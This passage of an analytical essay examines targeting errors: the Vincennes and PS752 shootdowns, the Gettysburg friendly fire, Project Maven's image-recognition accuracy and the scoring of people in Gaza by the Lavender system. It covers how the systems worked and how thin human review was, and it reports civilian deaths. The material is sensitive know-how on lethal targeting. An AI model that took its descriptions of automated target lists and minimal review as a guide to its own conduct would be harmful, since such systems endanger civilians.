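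The ship also called the aircraft repeatedly on military and international distress frequencies, and Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility. The inquiry judged that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to the distress channel. It also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and that American ships had too few suitable radios to listen for distress calls and talk to civilian controllers at the same time.

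The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. In that sense, his trust in the Vincennes's radar contributed to the disaster.

The same Navy history gives another explanation for the report of a descent. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides, and 4474 passed to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, the answer he got described that jet, which was descending at 450 knots. The US Department of Defense inquiry had concluded that its data showed no mix-up of tracks on the link between ships. Its timeline, however, shows an operator briefly calling up 4474 at 448 knots. That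 is close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for its target and well above the airliner's speed of about 380. But 4474 had dropped out of the system before Rogers fired, so confusion over track numbers can hardly account for every report of a descent.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was diving might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the issue either way. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computers. All three still supported Rogers's decision, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first announced that the aircraft was diving and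 outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF listening area follow the selected track. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm or correct important reports, especially any that changed the tactical picture just before firing. Crist promised to correct the order that treated all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Secretary of Defense promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

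### Flight PS752 and the misaligned radar

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were on alert for a counterattack. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error.

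Iran's investigators traced the misidentification of flight PS752 to a mobile missile unit whose crew had not realigned its direction system after a move. A misaligned unit still measures distance correctly, but it shows every aircraft in the wrong direction. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) cited an error of 107 degrees from Iran's first factual report, and Iran's final report gave 105. An airliner climbing away from the airport to the southeast therefore probably appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

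Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on Iran's reports, public videos and classified intelligence. The operator classified the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56. According to Iran, he tried to report it to his coordination centre at 06:14:19, but the message did not get through. He fired without an order 20 seconds later, and again half a minute after that. In this timeline, 43 seconds passed between the classification and the first launch, although an Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

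Iran's military already knew about the flight, having cleared the aircraft to start its engines about 17 minutes before take-off. The centre that coordinated civilian and military traffic also had radar and flight data for it. Iran has not explained how that information was supposed to reach the missile unit, or why it did not. The misalignment changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its height, so the operator may also have been able to see on his own screen that it was climbing, a sign that it was not an ordinary incoming missile.

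Someone could have found the misalignment well before PS752 took off, since the unit had been in position for about six hours. Four other airliners left the same airport between 05:00 and 05:39, and a misaligned radar would have shown them in the wrong place too. The Canadian team argued that the unit's commanders should have noticed. Comparing one airliner's known position with its position on the unit's screen would have revealed the error, and this could have been done before the final minute.

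Canada accepts that the operator who shot down Flight PS752 probably misidentified the aircraft, and it has no evidence contradicting Iran's claim that he fired without approval. It could not confirm that he tried to message his command center first. The two countries mainly disagree about who was responsible. Iran concentrates on the operator's mistakes, whereas Global Affairs Canada blames senior officials who put missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open. The Canadian team had no access to the witnesses or the unit, and Canada had a stake in the case because 55 of the dead were its citizens. However, Iran has not released evidence that would answer the team's questions about training and supervision.

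Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the operator had made all the same mistakes. Iran later indicted ten officials without naming them. In 2021 Canada was still pressing Iran for assurances that this would not happen again. It had also budgeted money to make its office for warning airlines about conflict zones permanent.

### The Gettysburg's failing IFF

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for more of these weapons. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, its pilot told investigators,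 quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

IFF should have identified the jets, but the Gettysburg's IFF system had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes its display was out of date or left out Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the replies did not match tracks shared between ships. The strike group had left these faults largely unaddressed. The crew on duty that night did not know that IFF was down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had just taken over from another shift and saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. A jet that gives no reply looks far more suspicious than it should to a crew that believes IFF is working. Telling the crew about the outage at the shift change might have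 prevented that.

Several other sources of identification were also working poorly. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. All four of the ship's ways of recognising a friendly jet were therefore degraded that night, and a crew who didn't know this could easily give too much weight to the lack of a friendly identification.

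Even so, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a voice call of "Stop shooting at us" and warnings of friendly fire that spread through the command while the ship could still shoot. According to The War Zone, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

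The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group it was supposed to protect, and its crew had not joined the planning for the 21 December air strikes on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake, but does not mention the failing equipment. The investigation itself covers both the equipment and these problems with training and teamwork. It judged the captain more harshly than the 1988 inquiry had judged Rogers, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew beforehand.

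Navy officers told reporters that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had introduced 15 training initiatives. They had found that the software fault that kept the Gettysburg's IFF from working properly with other systems was present across the surface fleet, not only on cruisers. By then, the fleet had sent more than 30 warships into the same campaign.

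## Image recognition in the Air Force test and Project Maven

Image-recognition software labels vehicles, buildings and people in pictures from drones and satellites. Its users often have more time than a Patriot crew and can examine the pictures themselves. But the software's accuracy depends on how closely new pictures resemble the ones it learned from, and a user who sees only a box and a score cannot judge that resemblance.

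### How a detector produces a label and a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A detector multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of these patterns, such as a wheel or a gun barrel. For each area that may contain an object, the detector produces the corners of a box and a raw score for every class it was trained to recognise, such as missile launcher, lorry and bus.

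Many detectors turn the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 with a formula called softmax. If z_k is the raw number for class k, that class's score is

score_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. With raw numbers of 4 for launcher, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus, the launcher's score is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94.

The raw numbers depend on training. Engineers run labelled pictures through the model, and a program adjusts the model's internal settings so that the correct labels score higher. A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, notes that such software can examine more than people can, though not necessarily more accurately.

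Training improves the scores only for the kinds of picture in the training set. Suppose every launcher in the set stands on sand and every lorry on tarmac. The model can then score well by responding partly to the sand, and it may label a lorry parked in the desert as a launcher. A new angle can also cause errors. A launcher seen from the side shows wheels and a raised tube, but from directly above it may look like a lorry carrying pipes because both are long rectangles. Snow hides edges, and a low sun adds shadows that the model may treat as part of the object.

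The score can stay high on such pictures because softmax only compares the classes with one another. If an unfamiliar view of a pipe lorry produces raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0, "launcher" again scores 0.94. The formula does not account for how different the new picture is from the training pictures. Engineers often add a class for "none of these", but the model has to learn that class from examples too.

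### The Air Force test

The US Air Force test mentioned earlier, in which a program was right about 25% of the time despite 90% confidence, involved a change of this kind. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in December 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force first tried the experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then switched to a different sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above.

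The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, though Defense One called this "a subtle tweak". Simpson's account therefore doesn't show which change caused the poor performance, or whether any one of them would have caused it alone.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that an algorithm becomes brittle when too many of its training images come from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions. Developers of driverless cars can film more streets, but a military may have plenty of overhead imagery and little else, and it can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Engineers therefore also train models on artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply missing angles, but any mistake about how the weapon looks from those angles becomes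 part of the training data.

The 25% accuracy Simpson described came from a test of an experimental program, so it does not show how often American targeting software fails in the field, although a 2026 article in Air Force Times gave it as the program's accuracy "in real conditions". The test still has a practical use for commanders. The records that accompany an image usually show which sensor took it and from what angle, so staff can tell when a view is new to the model without relying on the model's score.

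### Project Maven's first detectors

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to run image recognition on drone video. Analysts sometimes reviewed as little as 4% of the footage, Manson said in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026). By the end of the project's first year, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, who ran it until 2021, had detectors working at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia that American special forces used. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

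The first detectors annoyed the analysts, who soon stopped using them. The software processed each video frame separately and could detect a vehicle in one frame but miss it in the next, so the markings on the screen flickered. It also marked far too much. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and he persuaded them to try again and to adjust the display. For instance, they had to choose between an outlined box and a solid blob. A blob could cover whatever a man was carrying on his shoulder, which an analyst needs to see to check whether he is armed.

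Opinion began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm marked somebody hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Yet *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. A detector with that record can still help a team that examines every marking, because false ones take up the team's time but a true one may save a life. It would be dangerous if the team acted on its markings without checking them.

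Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports a much better early result. A week after combat trials began in the Middle East, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different places and "accuracy" may not mean the share of detections that are correct. But Weisgerber's *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own — Yet* reports that nearly two years after the Pentagon took AI to the battlefield, General Mike Holmes, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, still said the algorithms were less reliable than teams of people.

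### Accuracy in new terrain

Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of soldiers and Maven's algorithms in 2024. Using several kinds of imagery, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. The algorithms were correct about 60% of the time, and 30% or less in snow.

These percentages apparently describe how often the soldiers and the software recognised real tanks. They don't show how often either mistook something else for a tank, so they can't be used to calculate what share of Maven's "tank" labels were right. They also don't show whether people and software missed the same tanks. If their misses were independent, a team that used both would overlook about 6% of tanks (0.16 × 0.40). Snow that hides a tank from the software may hide it from an analyst too, so the real figure was probably higher.

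Other figures also show that accuracy depends on place. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can quickly change how the land looks. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder the software.

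When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms could not reliably recognise tanks in snow or tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the Americans gathered new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, which improved detection. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), soldiers similarly describe noticing that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather shifted and working with its developers to correct it. Quick retraining is a strength of the project, but somebody has to notice the decline first and label the new pictures correctly. Both are easier with a column of tanks on an open road than with a handful of vehicles among farm buildings.

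The 2024 percentages are dated, and more recent public statements are more favourable but less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image work in 2023, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes its detection as highly accurate. MeriTalk reported that by 2025 the agency had accredited two image models under formal evaluation criteria. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from SCSP, an American think tank that wants faster adoption, calls the technology mature for detecting changes in an area and tracking objects over time. Current detectors are therefore probably much better than the ones Bloomberg described. However, detecting that lorries have begun to visit a compound does not establish that it is a missile store.

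### From image recognition to the Maven Smart System

Cukor wanted a digital map, in addition to markings on a video, on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and strike it. He hoped Google would build it, but Google's employees protested against the project in 2018 and the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir, whose prototype became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting.

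According to Probasco, the version that the corps developed collects images and other sensor data, and users choose which algorithms to run on them. The system highlights images for analysts to review. When they propose a target, it sends the request up the chain of command for approval and then to a unit that can fire. Afterwards it stores the damage assessment. The original detector is now one component in a system that covers most of the kill chain.

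The first heavy use came during the war in Ukraine. From 2022 the corps sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", packages containing a possible target's approximate location, elevation and time of sighting. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they didn't want to appear to be fighting Russia directly. Kraus reports that they shared 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

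More than 179 data feeds now enter the system, according to GZERO Media (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that engineers added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system also proposed which unit should attack and with what weapon, and it could use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over its refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others. Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the steps around finding targets in images but do not find the targets themselves.

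Combining sources can improve checking if the sources are independent, such as a photograph of a launcher and a radio intercept from its crew. But a combined recommendation can hide where its evidence came from, so an officer who sees a single ranked target may not know that two feeds repeat one old database entry. An analyst using the original detector could at least compare the label with the picture it came from, while an analyst using a ranked list may have to trace several sources to learn which of them identified the target. Maven's role in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed.

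People also take part in fewer of the steps. Manson told The Verge that the 18th Airborne Corps once had humans at six points, including assessing the collected data, deciding to act, firing and reporting the result. With Maven's AI, the corps reduced these to two, deciding to act and acting, although people could still supervise the rest. One officer, describing to Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions, said "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may reflect either good labels or weak review, and his superiors would need to know how often he rejected wrong conclusions to tell which.

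### What Maven saves

The strongest evidence for Maven concerns staff and time. According to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched, in exercises, the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) presents the factor of 100 as a cut in the time needed, but Probasco describes a cut in staff.

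Other reports do describe savings in time. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that in one exercise a unit cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). Republic World reports that passing a target's data to a firing unit once took more than 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that Whitworth also credited computer vision with helping analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year. Much of the delay that Maven removed came from telephone calls, retyping and moving between separate computer systems. Removing that work need not weaken any check, because retyping a target's coordinates does not verify the target.

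A force can use the saved hours to examine each target longer or to strike more targets. An American official told Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the military could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. At 20 minutes per target, as in the earlier example, properly examining 5,000 targets would take more than 200 analysts working eight hours each. In the war against Iran, however, the White House counted slightly more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. About 15 analysts could examine that many at the same rate. That average pace would not in itself have prevented a careful second look, but the first day, with more than 1,000 strikes, would have required about three times as many analysts.

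Army leaders have also set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, counting targets that staff dismiss as well as those they choose. Airwars wrote that Maven could already do this, but Probasco and Breaking Defense describe it as an aim. If all 20 members of the cell did nothing but make these decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven's supporters also expect it to save lives. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. The operators had no help from Maven, and one member of its team later argued that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed AI on drone cameras. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Neither man could test his claim. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained that people who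 say it will save lives don't specify how. Kraus replies that software can spot civilians whom analysts overlook, which is plausible given the man in the bushes. Whether it saves lives in practice depends on whether anyone sets it to look for civilians and acts on what it finds.

A connected system might also expose a bad record sooner. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade had moved before the 1999 strike that hit it, and only some American maps showed the new address. Someone became worried and tried to call, but could not reach the right person in time. Manson suggests that a digital system could share such a doubt with everyone at once, or could carry the same wrong record through to a strike faster, with fewer pauses for anyone to object.

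### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's role in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, connects Manson's account with a survivor's.

Most American surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat and two friends were in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the attack blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

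The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. A more accurate detector would have found the same car, but judging its occupants a threat required other evidence, such as their movements, their weapons or intelligence about who they were. The published accounts do not show what evidence the commander had for that judgement, or whether the software contributed to it. Because the observers had missed the car until then, they presumably knew little about where it had come from. That history might have helped them distinguish men driving home from fighters coming to defend the compound.

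### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars had recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia for years, so the investigators could compare the periods before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures that The Intercept published.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
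| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths matches the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. Both changes are consistent with critics' fears that Maven would speed up the search for targets and weaken the checks on each one.

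They are equally consistent with a change in the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). Forces there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would not confirm or deny the change. Bot Mutiny adds that forces had also needed near certainty that the target was present, that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes, and that the military used more private contractors. Commanders who are allowed to strike on weaker evidence will probably strike more often and kill more civilians, whatever software they have.

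The timing makes it even harder to separate the two causes. The looser rules covered about nine months of the two years "before Maven" and all of the two years after. The operators at Baledogle also switched Maven off soon after it arrived and resumed using it only later. A sound comparison would need similar strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept itself concluded that a large enough comparison was close to impossible.

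Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the figures don't rule out that more people would have been killed under the same looser rules without it. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

The military may be unable to say which strikes the software influenced. Manson told The Verge that Maven's defenders expect a digital system to make targeting easier to audit. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson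 first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

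## Scoring people as targets with Lavender in Gaza

Maven's detectors label visible objects, such as a vehicle near a compound, whereas Lavender, an Israeli military program, reportedly labels people as members of an armed group, and a camera usually cannot show membership. Israeli officers say they used Lavender on a large scale in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240.

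Most public knowledge of the program comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), in which the journalist Yuval Abraham quoted six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds detail from the same six officers. The Israeli military denies the officers' central claims.

### From a score to a list

According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known operatives of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program identified traits these operatives shared, then searched for those traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Almost everyone received a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant,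 often changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method "positive-unlabeled learning" in Woodcock and Rehak (2026), *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender. Engineers have some confirmed examples of what they are looking for, here militants, and many other people about whom they know nothing for certain. The program scores those other people by how closely they resemble the confirmed militants.

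This makes mistakes hard to measure. An unknown man with a high score may be a civilian or an undiscovered militant, and the data alone cannot show which. The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet these were the people the army now wanted Lavender to find. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the confirmed cases included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on civil defence workers' phone habits will tend to give high scores to other civil defence workers.

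A threshold score determines who is on the list. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants and choosing a threshold for attack. He said people made the final decisions. B. told +972 Magazine that the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program also began to propose police officers and civil defence staff as targets.

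Another tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings and other physical objects that militants may be using. A third, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a listed person had entered his family's home, so that they could bomb it. The Gospel may overlap with the other tools, since the Post describes it as an umbrella system that also took in estimates from other algorithms.

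### The 20-second check

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked only senior commanders in their homes. An officer first had to cross-check evidence of the man's role and find out where he lived and when he was there. After 7 October the army decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, as a target, and intelligence staff could no longer do these checks for each name.

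About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had chosen a person. For junior suspects, the sources said, the only remaining check on the person was whether he was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. An officer could check this by listening to the suspect's voice. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of expected civilian casualties followed.

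The voice check used evidence that the score apparently did not. Wolf treats it as an example of a reviewer adding a new feature instead of rereading the machine's data. The check would catch a militant's phone that had passed to his wife. But B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would miss all of these because the new user was also male. It would also fail to exclude a militant's male relatives, a policeman whose calls resembled a militant's, and a man who shared an operative's name and nickname.

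One intelligence source defended the practice, saying that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but that for a junior militant the army accepted the program's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger can distort a person's judgement, which is a serious argument for using a score, but it does not justify giving the reviewer so little evidence for correcting the score.

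The sources disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants went on. One, called E., said it lasted only for the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save munitions. That is hard to reconcile with an approval given two weeks into the war, or with another source's statement that tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks later. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked after a 20-second check.

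### What 10% means for 37,000 people

If 10% of a list of 37,000 people is wrong, 3,700 people should not be on it. If the staff had checked a sample of 300 names, sampling error would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Lavender could have been very selective and still produced 3,700 false positives, because that is only about one in 600 of the nearly 2.3 million people who were not militants. The rate would be higher among men alone, but the base-rate problem is the same one that Patriot crews faced over Iraq.

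The 10% error rate also applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. In a hypothetical list of 20,000 names at that threshold, 2,000 would be wrong. If lowering the threshold added 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of them wrongly listed, the longer list would contain 7,100 errors, or 19%. Neither news organisation reports a second sample taken at the peak.

A larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as an error. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing. +972 Magazine takes the 10% error rate as the share of people outside the military wing, but a checker who accepted any affiliation would have counted a policeman as a correct identification. If another 10% of the sample were affiliated only with the civilian side, the share outside the military wing would be 20%, or 7,400 people on the longest list.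 One source asked whether a man who had left Hamas, or who helped it without drawing a salary, was an operative, and the error rate depends on the answer.

The Guardian reports that before the war, the United States and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. Even if Lavender had found all of them, its list of 37,000 names would still include 7,000 to 12,000 others. Some would be members of Islamic Jihad, and the estimates may have been too low, so the difference is not the number of mistakes. But it is a reason to ask how broadly the army defined an operative.

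Unit 8200 both developed Lavender and judged the sample, and nobody has published how its staff decided that a person was affiliated. If they used the same records that had produced his score, the test would mainly show that Lavender's output matched their reading of those records. Human sources or captured membership lists would have provided a better test, provided that Lavender had not already used them.

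The error rate covers only the person named, not the others in the house. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and one gave the example of a militant at home with ten other people. If 1,000 strikes on such houses killed everyone inside, 11,000 people would die. If 10% of the targets were wrong, perfect verification of status would stop 100 of the strikes and save 1,100 people. The other 900 strikes would still kill 9,000 civilians along with the correctly identified militants. Checking a man's membership cannot prevent those deaths, because they depend on the choice to attack men at home and on the number of civilian deaths that the army accepted.

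### The military's account

In April 2024 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

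According to a longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, a trained analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The IDF says a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for treating him as a target. It also says that its tools make analysis more precise and errors less likely, and that reports to the contrary rely on unidentified sources.

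Both accounts of the review could be accurate if staff broke or relaxed the rules, because the statement describes what the rules require and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. The military has not said how long reviews took or how many people in Lavender the analysts declined to propose as targets. Those figures would help to decide between the two accounts. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

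The disagreement over scoring is harder to resolve this way. The Unit 8200 lecture described a program that ranks people by their likeness to known militants, and three people familiar with the systems told the Post that Lavender scores people. The word "database" does not rule out such a score, but the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist apparently does. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

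The military also says that an analyst using the Gospel must independently examine a suggestion in light of the sources behind it, and of additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could apparently meet that requirement by rereading the intelligence that the program had used, which would not be an independent check.

### Later reporting on the reviews

The Washington Post, which spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents, described more variation in the reviews than Abraham did. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet proposals from Lavender and the Gospel. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. It reduced that to one when the war began.

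Checks sometimes fell short of even the reduced rule. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the army's Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. He thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in war, but said "then they sometimes cut all the work".

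Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation in a footnote arguing that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. The Post's reporting counts against the idea that everyone on the list got a 20-second review, but it independently supports the claim that some got only a check of their sex, which takes hardly any longer. The six officers said the army had authorised the short reviews after seeing the sample, and they did not blame the program for them. That authorisation is itself a case of commanders accepting a level of confidence. The most likely reading of both investigations is that reviews ranged from seconds to hours, and that the shortest were of junior suspects early in the war.

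With the staff it had, the army could probably have spent minutes rather than seconds reviewing each name if it had accepted a slower campaign. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory" in the war's early days. If they had split 37,000 names equally, 20-second checks would have taken each person about 41 minutes. Reviews of 20 minutes per name would have taken each person about 41 hours, or roughly five working days, and five-hour reviews more than 600 hours. The real figures would be higher, because not all of the 300 were analysts and they also had to examine the Gospel's proposals.

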